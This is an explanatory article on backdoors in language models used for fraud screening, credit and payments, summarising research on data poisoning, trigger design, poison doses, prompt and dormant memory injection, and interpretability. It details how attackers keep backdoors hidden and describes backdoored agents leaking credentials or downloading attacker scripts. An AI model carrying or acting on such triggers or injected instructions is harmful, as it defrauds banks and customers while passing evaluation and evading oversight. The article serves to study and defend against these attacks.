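# Backdoors and hidden triggers in language models that make financial decisions

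## What is a backdoor in a language model, and which financial decisions could it affect?

A backdoor in a language model is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants by tampering with the model's training. It is stored in the model's weights, the numbers that determine what the model produces. The model responds normally to ordinary input, so the people who use it see nothing odd. When a certain feature, called the trigger, appears in the input, the model produces an output that the attacker chose beforehand, called the payload. The trigger can be a word, a date, a topic or a speaker's voice, and the payload can be a sentence, a decision or a command to another piece of software.

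Banks, payment companies and investment firms now use language models to help screen payments for fraud, assess borrowers, advise customers and, in a few cases, trade or make payments. A backdoor could cause such a model to approve a fraudulent transfer or a bad loan. Researchers have mostly measured backdoors in coding, shopping and chat tasks, so there is little direct evidence from finance. Their figures apply to financial tasks only to the extent that those tasks resemble the ones tested.

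### Weights, training and tool calls

A language model consists of ordinary code and weights. In introducing its research on detecting backdoors, Microsoft describes the weights as large tables of numbers. The code combines the input with the weights to produce output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

Developers first set a model's weights by pretraining, in which they run the model over an enormous body of text and adjust the weights until it predicts the next token well. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller dataset for a particular task. For example, a bank could fine-tune a general model on old payments and the verdicts its fraud analysts reached. Let W be one table of weights in the fine-tuned model and W_ref the same table in a trusted original. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) describes the difference ΔW = W − W_ref as exactly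 what fine-tuning did to that table. Most of the difference concerns the ordinary task. If there is a backdoor, the difference contains that too, but no label shows which entries belong to it.

A language model by itself only produces output. A tool call is a structured command in that output that other software executes, such as looking up a balance, holding a payment, or placing an order. An agent is a language model that works over several steps by making tool calls. Connecting a model to tools changes what a bad output can do, because the other software may simply carry it out.

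### The fraud-review case

The example used throughout comes from *Hidden Risks of Jev* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of Jev, a commercial model that returns a typed answer and a probability instead of free text. A new account starts several large transfers to recipients it has never paid. The bank's software passes this description to the model and asks whether the transaction should go to fraud review. The model answers yes, with a probability of 0.87. When a meaningless two-letter string precedes the same description, a backdoored model answers no, with a probability of 0.94, and the transaction skips review.

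The string is the trigger and the "no" is the payload. The string changes nothing about the payment and is not evidence that the transfer is honest. The probabilities are invented for illustration; Wang and colleagues planted and measured their backdoors in customer-support tasks.

Three numbers describe how well a backdoor works:

- The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears. In the running case, it is the share of suspicious payments carrying the string that the model waves through.
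- The false activation rate is the share of untriggered inputs on which the payload appears anyway. Many papers call this the false positive rate.
- Clean accuracy is the share of untriggered inputs that the model handles correctly.

An attacker wants a high attack success rate, a false activation rate near zero and clean accuracy no worse than an honest model's. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) came close to all three in a software-engineering agent. Their trigger was the year in the system date, and their payload was an extra tool call that sent the user's credentials to the attacker. For comparison, they trained an honest model on the same conversations without the poisoned half, which paired the trigger with the payload. The results below are for a model with four billion weights, tested on 1,000 conversations of each kind.

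| Model | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | False activation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 57.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Honest fine-tuning | 87.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning with poisoned examples | 88.0% | 99.6% | 0.3% |

The backdoored model has slightly higher clean accuracy than the model without a backdoor, so a buyer comparing the two on that measure would have no reason to prefer the one without. Both are far better at the job than the model they started from.

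Attackers can also reduce how often ordinary queries set off a backdoor by accident. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) tested backdoored agents that leak user data through their tools. One-word triggers set off the payload on 0.8% to 1.2% of 5,000 ordinary queries, depending on the model, while triggers that combined two words did so on 0.2% or 0.3%. The attack success rate stayed above 94% in every configuration.

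These measures are harder to interpret when the payload is an ordinary answer. A clean coding agent never uploads credentials to a stranger, so a single upload reveals the backdoor. But a clean fraud model often answers "no review needed", and sometimes it is wrong. When Wang and colleagues asked NanoJev, a small untampered model, a yes-or-no question about cancelling subscriptions, it answered yes in 6% of cases where the right answer was no. A fraud model with the same error rate on payments that deserve review would miss 600 out of 10,000. A backdoor with a false activation rate of 0.3% would add about 30 more, which few banks would notice. This calculation uses figures from other tasks, not measurements in a bank, but it suggests that a backdoor in a yes-or-no financial decision may be harder to detect from its false activations than one that makes a strange tool call. An attack success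 rate is therefore informative only when compared with the rate at which a clean model gives the same answer.

### Four things that resemble a backdoor

Several other problems can make a model misbehave under special conditions. We can distinguish most of them from a backdoor by imagining the model's weights replaced with a clean copy and everything else unchanged. If a backdoor was the cause, the misbehaviour would stop.

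In prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions or false claims in the text that the model reads, without needing to alter its weights. In the running case, a criminal might use the payment reference to say that the account history is out of date and that staff have already verified the recipient. Wang and colleagues tested this approach on the unaltered model in the official Jev service, again with customer-support questions. When the injected text said the existing context was wrong and then supplied invented circumstances, the model gave the attacker's answer in every routing and cancellation case. Cruder injections were erratic. Pretending to speak with special authority worked in 93.5% of routing cases but in none of the cancellation cases.

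A prompt injection is also often easier to spot than a backdoor trigger. An injection has to persuade or instruct the model, so an analyst who reads the payment reference can often see its purpose. A trigger need not mean anything and may be as ordinary as a date. Pallakonda and colleagues point out that filtering the input cannot remove such a trigger unless the defender already knows what it is. *When AI Meets Wall Street*, a survey by Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), classes backdoors as attacks on training and prompt injection as an attack on systems already in operation. The backdoors it lists concern credit approval and fraud screening, but the examples come from federated learning, in which several institutions train one model jointly.

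Instructions planted in an agent's memory are easy to confuse with a backdoor because they too lie dormant until some condition holds. Many agents keep notes between sessions. An agent that reads a supplier's message in March might store a remark that payments to a certain account need no review, then retrieve it in June and act on it. The condition is stored in the notes, so wiping the memory removes it, but replacing the model may not. In Fraunhofer IIS's *The Hidden Threat of Dormant Injections in Long-Term LLM Agents*, Ching-Yu Kao describes experiments of this kind on agents doing financial tasks. The planted instructions reliably influenced later decisions across different underlying models. Defences that work against immediate injections often failed to detect them until the agent had already taken a risky action. These results are preliminary and reported without figures, but they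 are among the few from a financial setting.

Malware in a model file is a more familiar problem than a backdoor. An attacker can hide code in a downloaded model file, and the code runs when somebody loads the file. Microsoft treats this as ordinary software tampering, with malware scanners as the first line of defence. In the running case, the code might copy the bank's customer database while the model still answers every fraud question correctly. A malware scanner can't find a backdoor in the weights, because the backdoor is harmful behaviour the model has learned and contains no code.

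An ordinary defect can also appear only in rare cases. A fraud model might clear suspicious payments whenever the recipient's name is in a script that hardly occurred in its training data. Nobody planned this, yet from the outside it looks just like a trigger and a payload, and Microsoft acknowledges that benign failures can produce backdoor-like behaviour. Untampered models also make plain errors. NanoJev, for example, got the severity wrong for more than a quarter of the customer issues it saw. A backdoor differs from a defect because somebody chose the condition and can produce it at will. Pallakonda and colleagues could establish this for their agent because they could compare it with its untampered twin. A bank that finds one strange clearance in its logs has no twin for comparison, and may never learn whether a backdoor or a defect caused it. The difference may have little effect on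 the size of the loss, since a fraudster who stumbles on a defect can also use it repeatedly.

### Where language models take part in financial decisions

*The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, is the widest recent survey. Its respondents included 203 financial technology companies and 149 traditional institutions. Firms reported the following use of AI for the decisions relevant here.

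| Use | Full deployment | Pilot or development |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud detection | 29% | 28% |
| Credit risk and underwriting | 26% | 28% |
| Payments monitoring | 22% | 25% |
| Trading and portfolio intelligence | 8% | 24% |
| Professional financial advice | 7% | 21% |

These numbers cover all AI, including statistical models much older than language models, so the numbers for language models alone can't be higher. The share of newer systems is clearly growing. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of British financial firms, published their fourth survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), in October. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin, in *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), generative AI made up 56% of the AI systems that firms reported. The largest group of systems was in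 operations and IT, which are not closely involved in decisions about customers' money.

Fraud screening is the clearest example of agents at work. Lloyds Banking Group runs several agents during customer calls to check identity, analyse transactions and assess the risk of a scam, and staff can override the agents' suggestions (Scottish Financial News, *Bank of Scotland deploys agentic AI to shield customers from fraud*). Within 90 days, the system supported staff on more than 10,600 cases of suspected debit-card fraud, according to the Polish outlet Infor.pl (*Agenci AI już pracują w bankach. Ludzie wciąż patrzą im na ręce*). This is close to the running example, except that a person makes the final decision.

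In credit, the documented uses usually come one step before the decision. Lloyds has cut income verification for mortgages from days to seconds, according to CX Today's *AI Agents + Humans*. A false result from that check would feed into the loan decision that follows.

Much AI financial advice comes from outside regulated firms. *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (The Paypers, 2026) reports an FCA finding that 80% of people aged 18 to 40 with little investing experience have used AI for help with their investments. A backdoor in a general-purpose chatbot could affect these people even if no bank had deployed the chatbot.

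Large firms are most cautious about using AI in trading. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades on its own, according to *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), in which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 relays reporting by the Financial Times.

AI agents already make payments, but the practice is new. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) mentions several pilots among the applicants to the FCA's testing programmes, and the UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* still describes such payments as an emerging use. Cryptocurrency platforms have gone further. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security in commerce conducted by AI agents, cites an unaudited figure of over $3 million in transactions between agents on one platform, with no escrow or verification.

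Firms did not build many of these systems themselves. In the Cambridge survey, 63% of financial firms ran internal workflows on foundation models, which are large general models, trained by other companies. Lewis Silkin reports that suppliers provide 53% of the AI systems British firms consider most important. It also reports that 24% of firms rely on deep technical understanding of third-party systems, compared with 77% for systems they develop in-house. Most firms therefore have to trust what a supplier tells them about the model's weights.

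### How much a model may do without a person

Whether a payload can move money depends on the authority that the firm has given the model. Mao and colleagues distinguish four levels of autonomy in financial operations:

- Level 0, advisory: the agent analyses and recommends, and people take every action.
- Level 1, supervised: the agent proposes transactions and may execute types that people have approved in advance, within strict limits. People decide the exceptions.
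- Level 2, delegated: the agent executes a broad range of transactions within policy constraints, and people review its work periodically.
- Level 3, fully autonomous: the agent runs a portfolio or a financial operation by itself. People set only goals and constraints.

At Levels 2 and 3, a payload can move money with no person involved in that transaction. At Level 1, it can do so only if the payment is of a pre-approved type and under the limit, such as a modest, routine supplier payment sent to the wrong account. At Level 0, a person must always act before any money moves, but that person may be acting on a recommendation the attacker chose.

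Most agents in British finance appear to be near the bottom of this scale. In the Bank of England and FCA survey, 80% of respondents had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people make and carry out, and 2% had given agents broad autonomy. Fewer than one in ten expected agents to approve customer outcomes, execute trades or initiate payments, even counting planned deployments. Legal 500 notes that the detailed findings come from 105 full responses and describe the firms that took part, not the whole sector. At that sample size, 2% is about two firms.

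By contrast, a June report by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit organisation, found that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those firms gave them autonomy, according to CIO Dive. The findings probably differ because "autonomy" covers different things. An agent that may search records or draft a letter unasked has some autonomy, but it would not count as having broad autonomy in the British survey. The British wording is more useful for judging whether a payload could move money, because it refers directly to trades and payments.

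Still, an agent's job title can be misleading. The fraud model in the running case can decide which transfers go through, even though it only flags payments and has no tool for transferring money. Suppose the bank automatically releases every payment the model doesn't flag, and analysts review only the flagged ones. An unflagged payment then goes through without anyone seeing it, so the model is at Level 2 in terms of who approves the individual transaction. Zeng and colleagues describe much of financial AI similarly, with outputs that start automatic steps, such as blocking a transaction or approving credit, and little opportunity for people to intervene.

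In real Level 0 arrangements, staff can also come to defer to the model over time. Infor.pl reports that the recommendations of Lloyds' fraud agents proved right in more than 90% of cases, and that staff changed 30% fewer recommendations. The recommendations may have improved, or staff may have come to trust them more. Staff would trust a backdoored model just as much, because it gets the same ordinary cases right as a model without a backdoor.

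## How does training teach a model to obey a hidden trigger?

An attacker usually plants a backdoor with the same training procedure an honest developer would use, changing only the examples or the feedback. An attacker who has the weights can also edit them directly. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a number called the loss, which measures how far the model's outputs are from the answers in the training data. If the attacker supplied some of those answers, the same adjustments teach the model the attacker's rule along with the intended task.

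### The training objective

Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorLLM*, a benchmark of backdoor attacks, write the objective as a sum of two losses:

total loss = L_clean + λ · L_backdoor

L_clean is the average loss on clean examples, and L_backdoor is the average loss on poisoned examples, which pair the trigger with the payload. The number λ sets how much the poisoned examples count. An attacker who can only add data can't set λ, but adding more poisoned examples has a similar effect because each one adds to the total loss.

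The usual loss for an example is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the answer in the training data. If the correct answer for a suspicious payment is "yes, review it", a model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.87 has a loss of 0.14. If the probability fell to 0.06, the loss would be 2.8.

To see why both losses can be low at once, suppose first that the attacker uses no trigger and relabels 10% of the suspicious payments as "no". The training data then gives two different answers for the same kind of payment, and the model can't fit both. The average loss on these payments is lowest, at about 0.33, when the model gives "no" a probability of 0.1. It would still send every suspicious payment to review, but with less confidence.

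If the relabelled payments all begin with the meaningless two-letter string, the model can bring both losses close to zero by giving "no" a probability near 1 when the string is present and near 0 when it is absent. No input has two different labels, so the model can learn the backdoor without getting worse at its job.

The objective does not specify which part of the input is the trigger. Training favours whatever feature best separates the poisoned examples from the clean ones, and that feature may be broader than the attacker intended. Pallakonda and colleagues avoided this problem by building pairs of conversations that were identical except for the date and the extra tool call. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) used a less tightly controlled trigger, a citation of one numbered internet standard from the RFC series. The backdoored model responded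 to citations of any RFC, with an average attack success rate of 96%, compared with 17% for similar citations of other standards. A different model trained with the same trigger responded instead to the ordinary word "per" at the start of the citation.

An attacker may also want the trigger to work in only one task. If every triggered example carries the payload, the model may learn to give odd answers wherever the trigger appears. To prevent this, the attacker can add triggered examples from other tasks and leave their labels correct. To keep its loss low, the model must then produce the payload only when the trigger appears in the target task. If a bank uses one model to screen payments and sort complaints, the trigger would clear payments but have no effect on complaints. An employee who noticed the trigger in a complaint and tested it there would find nothing wrong.

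### The NanoJev experiment

The October 2026 study by Wang and colleagues trained NanoJev on all three kinds of example. It measured the results on customer-support routing, in which the model sends a message to billing, technical support or delivery, and the fraud-review case is only an illustration.

They started with 1,000 clean examples: 375 on routing, 250 on whether a customer wants to cancel a subscription, and 375 on how severe a reported problem is. To make a poisoned example, they took a routing message that did not belong with billing, put the trigger at the front and changed the label to "billing". They made 50 or 100 of these, and added 125 triggered examples from the other two tasks with their correct labels. They call the two doses 5% and 10% because they divide by the number of clean examples, but the poisoned examples make up 4.3% and 8.2% of all the training data.

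In the supervised version, the attacker changes only the data. Training minimises −log p over the whole mixture, plus a penalty for moving the model's answers far from the original model's. The loss is computed the same way for the false "billing" labels as for the true ones.

In the reinforcement-learning version, the model samples several answers to each question and training makes the better-rewarded answers more likely. The reward for an answer a is

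r = c − p(a)

where c is 1 if the answer matches the label and 0 if it doesn't, and p(a) is the probability the model gave to that answer. Subtracting p(a) penalises confident mistakes more than hesitant ones. The attacker leaves this formula alone and changes which answer counts as correct.

In the fraud-review case, again with invented probabilities, suppose the string is present, the model gives "no" a probability of 0.1, and it samples one "yes" and one "no". The poisoned label is "no", so "no" gets a reward of 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 and "yes" gets 0 − 0.9 = −0.9. Training compares each reward with the average reward of the other samples. The reward for "no" is 1.8 higher, so training raises its probability. For the same payment without the string, "yes" is correct and gets 0.1, while "no" gets −0.1, so training raises the probability of "yes" instead.

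This method works only if the model sometimes samples the answer the attacker wants. If every sampled answer is "yes", all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the example. A model with two or three permitted answers will soon sample the one the attacker wants, but an agent would hardly ever make a particular malicious tool call by chance. That may be why Pallakonda and colleagues planted their backdoor with supervised training and used reinforcement learning only afterwards.

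Wang and colleagues tested two triggers, the rare string "cf" and the familiar name "james bond". Each result is an average over three runs.

| Training | Trigger | Poison rate | Clean accuracy, all tasks | Attack success rate, routing | Accuracy on triggered inputs, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | either | – | 84.0% | 2.0% | 95.2% |
| Supervised | cf | 5% | 92.3% | 76.1% | 94.8% |
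| Supervised | cf | 10% | 90.4% | 92.9% | 94.2% |
| Supervised | james bond | 5% | 92.6% | 89.0% | 94.3% |
| Supervised | james bond | 10% | 90.5% | 100.0% | 91.6% |
| Reinforcement learning | cf | 5% | 92.5% | 82.8% | 93.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | cf | 10% | 91.7% | 96.4% | 93.8% |
| Reinforcement learning | james bond | 5% | 94.0% | 98.2% | 92.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | james bond | 10% | 93.2% | 100.0% | 92.5% |

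With only 50 poisoned examples, the trigger redirected between 76% and 98% of messages. Accuracy on the other tasks fell by at most 3.6 points when the trigger was present, so the backdoor mostly affected routing. The table has no run without the 125 correctly labelled examples, so we can't tell how much they helped limit the backdoor to routing.

Clean accuracy rose in every run because all the models also trained on the three tasks. Doubling the poisoned data lowered clean accuracy by one or two points each time.

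Reinforcement learning produced a stronger backdoor than supervised training in every comparison except one, where both reached 100%. Wang and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning strengthens the link between trigger and answer more directly. This advantage may not hold generally, since Pallakonda and colleagues found that reinforcement learning added almost nothing to a backdoor that already worked on 99.6% of triggered inputs.

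The familiar name also worked better than the rare string, and Wang and colleagues think its meaning helped. But the name is also longer, and two triggers are too few to separate the effect of meaning from that of length. If meaning does help, an attacker would not need strange strings that a payment system might reject. The routing test set had only 75 messages, so small differences in the table may be due to chance.

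### How many poisoned examples an attacker needs

Researchers long described the dose of poison as a percentage of the training data, which implied that large models should be hard to poison because an attacker would need to supply far more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by pretraining 72 models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and the larger ones received proportionally more text. The attack was meant to make a model produce gibberish after the trigger. The team measured this by perplexity, which is high when text looks random, and counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger.

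At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a working backdoor, and perplexity rose by more than 200. With 100 documents, no model acquired a working backdoor. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and only 0.00016% for the largest, yet the attack worked about equally well across sizes.

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, which is closer to what a bank would do. Souly and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, and varied the training data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They fitted this curve to the results:

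attack success rate = 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β)

Here n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples. The formula gives an attack success rate of 80% with about 30 poisoned examples when n is 1,000 and about 34 when n is 100,000. The paper warns that other formulas could fit the same data, so the exact numbers mean little. Its experiments also show the weak dependence on n directly. GPT-3.5 Turbo needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to pass an 80% success rate on an attack that made it switch to German, at all three dataset sizes, the largest a hundred times the smallest.

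A likely reason is that each poisoned example strengthens the link between the trigger and the payload, while clean examples, which don't contain the trigger, do little to weaken it. Souly and colleagues suggest that the model needs a certain number of successive weight updates that include poisoned data. In support of this, they found that the model needed more poisoned examples in total when each update contained many of them.

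Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, planted a general fondness for something, such as Catholicism, without a trigger. In this case the share of poisoned examples did matter, since 2,000 among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. This fits the explanation above. Without a trigger, clean and poisoned examples involve the same kinds of input, so they pull the model in opposite directions, as with the relabelled payments with no string.

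Clean data can weaken a backdoor. In fine-tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues, attacks worked best when the poisoned examples were spread evenly through training. When they all came at the start, the clean data that followed mostly erased the backdoor. The attacks also needed more poisoned examples when the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, was lower. Reaching 80% success took 20 examples at the highest rate tested and 90 at the lowest.

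If a backdoor's success depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data, a bank would have a harder time finding the poison. For example, if a bank fine-tunes a fraud model on a million past payments and 250 of them (0.025%) are poisoned, an analyst who inspects 1,000 payments at random has only a 22% chance of seeing any of the poisoned ones. The figure of 250 comes from work on pretraining backdoors that make a model output gibberish, and a fraud model might need more or fewer.

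### When the backdoor stays hidden

Unlike Souly and colleagues, Pallakonda and colleagues tested agents, using 161 training runs on a model with four billion weights. They varied the number of poisoned conversations from 25 to 3,181 and the number of benign ones from 795 to 3,181. They counted a backdoor as installed when its attack success rate reached 90%.

No run with fewer than 750 poisoned conversations installed the backdoor, and success became common from about 1,000. The researchers conclude that the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data, determines whether a backdoor installs. The best evidence for this is that 750 poisoned conversations failed even when they made up 49% of the data. The researchers also report no steady trend when they group the runs by share, but this argument is weaker because the proportion of successful runs rises from 0 of 18 in the lowest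 group to 4 of 4 in the highest, with one clear dip. The amount of benign data also varied only fourfold, compared with a hundredfold in the fine-tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues. The agent results are therefore consistent with a rule based on counts, but they are a weaker test of it than those experiments.

The amount of benign data strongly affected whether the backdoor stayed hidden. This table covers the 63 runs in which training installed the backdoor.

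| Benign conversations | Backdoors installed | False activation rate of 2% or less | Median false activation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 795 | 11 | 0 | 94% |
| 1,193 | 10 | 1 | 86% |
| 1,591 | 7 | 3 | 13% |
| 1,988 | 7 | 6 | 0.5% |
| 2,386 | 5 | 5 | 0.5% |
| 3,181 | 23 | 23 | 0.3% |

With too little benign data, the model learned the payload but not the condition, so it made the malicious call almost regardless of the date. When poisoned conversations did not outnumber benign ones, 31 of 36 installed backdoors stayed inactive on ordinary requests, compared with 7 of 27 when they did. The L_clean term in the training objective penalises the payload when the trigger is absent, and a small benign set applies that penalty too seldom. An attacker who poisons a bank's large, mostly benign dataset would not need to add benign examples, because the bank's own data would supply them.

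Chance also affected how well models learned the backdoor. In one setting, Pallakonda and colleagues trained four models on the same data and changed only the random seed. The attack success rates were 23%, 89%, 99.6% and 99.7%, although the final training losses differed by less than 0.007. The losses may have been so close because the malicious call is a small part of a long conversation, so failing to learn it barely changes the average. A developer could not tell from the training loss whether a model had learned the backdoor.

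### Why the doses differ

The experiments suggest very different doses:

| Experiment | Training | Payload | Poisoned examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lelle | Adapter, 1.5 billion weights | Label a malicious prompt as harmless | 15 gave 31% success; 25 gave 100% |
| Wang and colleagues | Fine-tuning, 0.6 billion weights | Route a message to billing | 50 gave 76–98%; 100 gave 93–100% |
| Souly and colleagues | Fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 Turbo | Answer in German | 50–90 for 80% success |
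| Souly and colleagues | Pretraining, 0.6–13 billion weights | Gibberish | 250 worked; 100 did not |
| Pallakonda and colleagues | Adapter, 4 billion weights | Extra tool call that leaks credentials | None installed below 750 |

The experiments differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to one cause, but the trigger and the payload probably both matter. Souly and colleagues used rare strings as triggers. The agent's trigger was the year 2026, and its benign examples also contained dates, so the model had to learn to treat one year differently from the others. It also had to produce an exact command, whereas a classifier only has to change one label.

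The same type of trigger can work much more reliably for some payloads than for others. Li and colleagues tested one of their simpler triggers with three payloads in an older model, Llama 2 7B. The trigger produced the wrong sentiment label 99% of the time, a refusal 55% of the time and slanted text 5% of the time. The untampered model already gave the attacker's sentiment label on 54% of triggered inputs, so the backdoor raised that rate by 45 percentage points.

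The task in Lelle's experiment is the closest to fraud screening. The model had to flag malicious prompts, and the backdoor made it pass them as harmless. On a model with seven billion weights, five poisoned examples gave an attack success rate of 58%. Giving the adapter less capacity weakened the attack, and 25 examples worked only about half the time. If these results carried over to payments, an attacker might need only dozens of poisoned examples to backdoor a yes-or-no fraud model. However, Lelle used only 546 clean training examples, far fewer than a bank would use.

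Even for similar payloads, the number of poisoned examples needed to plant a backdoor varies from model to model. *ToxScreen* (2026) reports that backdoors causing misclassification worked well in most models it tested, from 1 to 70 billion weights, but succeeded only 2% to 15% of the time in Llama 3.1 8B. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), 100 poisoned examples gave at least 99% success in some scenarios, while others stayed below 8% even at twice the poison rate. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) found that attack success also ranged from 3% to 80% depending on which examples received the trigger, with their number and everything else held fixed. A bank that tests its exposure with randomly chosen examples could therefore badly underestimate how often a careful attacker would succeed.

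The figure of 250 documents is less certain to apply when the payload is an action. Anthropic, which took part in the pretraining study, cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more complex behaviour. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) gives some support for this. When poison made up 0.01% of a corpus of 100 billion tokens, or about ten million tokens, the trigger worked on at most 1.4% of prompts after later training. Souly and colleagues used less than a twentieth of that amount to make models produce gibberish, and their models did not have to keep the backdoor through later training.

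### What happens inside the model

A language model processes text in layers. In each layer, an attention block moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward block transforms the information at each position. Both add their results to a running total called the residual stream, which later layers take as input.

In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) looked for a trigger in each of these places. They studied Gaperon, a family of English and French models whose training included harmless backdoors. Three Latin-sounding words after an English prompt make the model continue in French, and another three make it continue in German.

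Earlier work on the French trigger, which Antoun and colleagues summarise, had mapped the path in the eight-billion-weight model:

1. Early attention blocks gather information about the trigger words at the position of the last one.
2. The residual stream carries this signal through the middle layers, in a form that ordinary tests for the language of the text miss.
3. The feed-forward block in the last layer converts the signal into higher probabilities for French words.

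The trigger therefore makes use of the model's existing ability to write French. It does not need a separate hidden program.

To break the signal down further, the team used sparse autoencoders. These are small additional networks that rewrite a model's internal state x as a sum of a few active features chosen from many thousands:

x ≈ b + Σ h_j · d_j

Here b is a constant, h_j is how active feature j is, and d_j is the direction in which it moves the state. A feature counted as a detector if it was active on triggered prompts but not on ordinary translation requests or other text. The translation requests were meant to rule out features that simply respond to French. A feature also counted as controlling the output if setting h_j to zero stopped the switch on triggered prompts, or if adding d_j to a prompt without the trigger caused the switch.

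In layer 15 of the eight-billion-parameter model, the team found perfect or near-perfect detectors in the attention block, the feed-forward block and the residual stream. For French, only the residual stream detectors gave much control. Adding one made the model continue in French on 89% of prompts without a trigger, compared with about 2% for features from the attention and feed-forward blocks. Removing a selected group from the residual stream reduced the share of triggered prompts that the model continued in French from 82% to 3%.

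For the German trigger, removing residual-stream features reduced German responses from 92% of triggered prompts to none, but adding the same features to ordinary prompts produced no German. Antoun and colleagues attribute this to German making up less than 1% of the training data. Features near the end of the model reflected that it was already writing French, and removing them did not stop the French.

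An investigator could therefore find and delete a feature that identifies triggered inputs perfectly, and still leave the backdoor working. The backdoor's location may also vary between models. In Lelle's classifier, the strongest effect came from feed-forward blocks in the middle and later layers. Overwriting the output of one part of those blocks reduced the response to the trigger from 73% to 3%.

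In a fraud model, the payload would be approval, an answer the model already gives to legitimate payments. If the trigger worked as it does in Gaperon, it would send a suspicious payment through the same processing that approves a legitimate one, and the last layers might look normal. This extrapolates from language switching in models with one and eight billion weights, and a backdoor that makes tool calls may work differently.

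## Who could plant a backdoor in a financial firm's model, and at what stage?

Many people handle a language model before a bank uses it, and an attacker could plant a backdoor at any stage. A developer collects text from the web, pretrains the model on it, and then trains it to follow instructions and use tools. If the developer publishes the weights, other people may compress or fine-tune them and upload their own versions. The bank may fine-tune one of these on its own data, store the finished weights and load them into its production system.

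| Stage | Who could do it | What they must control |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | Anyone who can publish text on the web | Enough documents that end up in the training data |
| Published model or adapter | The developer, or anyone who uploads a modified copy | A file that the bank chooses to download |
| Fine-tuning data | A data supplier, a contractor who labels data, an employee | Some of the examples and their answers |
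| Environment where agents collect training data | The owner of a website or tool that the agent uses | What the page or tool returns to the agent |
| Stored weights | An employee, or an intruder with a stolen account | Write access to the weight files |

Far more people can post on the web than can overwrite a bank's model files. But someone who poisons web text knows little about the finished model, and their backdoor has to survive all the later training. An employee who edits the final weights knows more about the model and doesn't have to worry that later training will remove the backdoor.

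### Pretraining data

Developers take much of their pretraining data from web pages, so an attacker may not need to break into anything. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) studies text that attackers post in user comments to poison this data. The paper finds that pages where anyone can post without logging in make up a significant fraction of the web that crawlers can reach. It suggests that developers strip out comments, give such pages less weight, or compare snapshots of a page to find text that appeared between crawls.

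The October 2026 study *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* traced poisoned data from pretraining to a working agent. The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens of web text. Poison made up 0.1% of the text, or about half a million documents. All later training used clean data and consisted of supervised training on terminal commands and general questions, training on safety preferences, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. The payload was a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's server, so the attacker could change the script at any time without touching the model again.

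The researchers compared a rare trigger with an ordinary one. The rare trigger was a row of ten unusual punctuation marks, which an attacker would have to place in something the agent reads. The ordinary trigger was any file path containing "anthropic", which could appear on the target's own machines without the attacker doing anything.

They also compared two kinds of poisoned document. Demonstrations were invented conversations in which the user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the payload. Declarations were ordinary-looking texts, such as changelogs and forum answers, that stated that the trigger calls for the command.

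The table gives the attack success rate after all training, averaged over three runs. The first figure is the percentage of prompts for which at least one of 32 attempts produced the payload. The figure in brackets is the rate for a single attempt.

| Documents | Trigger | 0.6 billion weights | 1.7 billion weights | 4 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Ordinary path | 13.1% (0.7%) | 51.9% (10.9%) | 92.7% (50.9%) |
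| Declarations | Rare string | 2.1% (0.1%) | 4.0% (0.4%) | 10.5% (1.8%) |
| Demonstrations | Ordinary path | 0.0% (0.0%) | 0.3% (0.0%) | 3.2% (0.1%) |
| Demonstrations | Rare string | 0.0% (0.0%) | 0.0% (0.0%) | 0.0% (0.0%) |

The study's figure of roughly 92% is therefore the chance of at least one success in 32 attempts. On a single attempt, the same backdoor worked about half the time. The researchers chose the higher figure because a deployed agent may encounter the trigger many times, and the attacker needs to succeed only once. That makes sense for a payload that takes over a computer, but a fraud model usually judges a payment once, so the single-attempt rate is a better guide to the running example.

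Repeating a prompt also helped less than the single-attempt success rate would suggest. In the run with the strongest rare-string backdoor, the payload appeared in 4.0% of single attempts. If every attempt had the same chance, about 73% of prompts would have produced the payload at least once in 32 attempts, but only 20% did. The successes must have clustered on certain prompts, so an attacker would probably gain more by varying the prompt than by repeating it.

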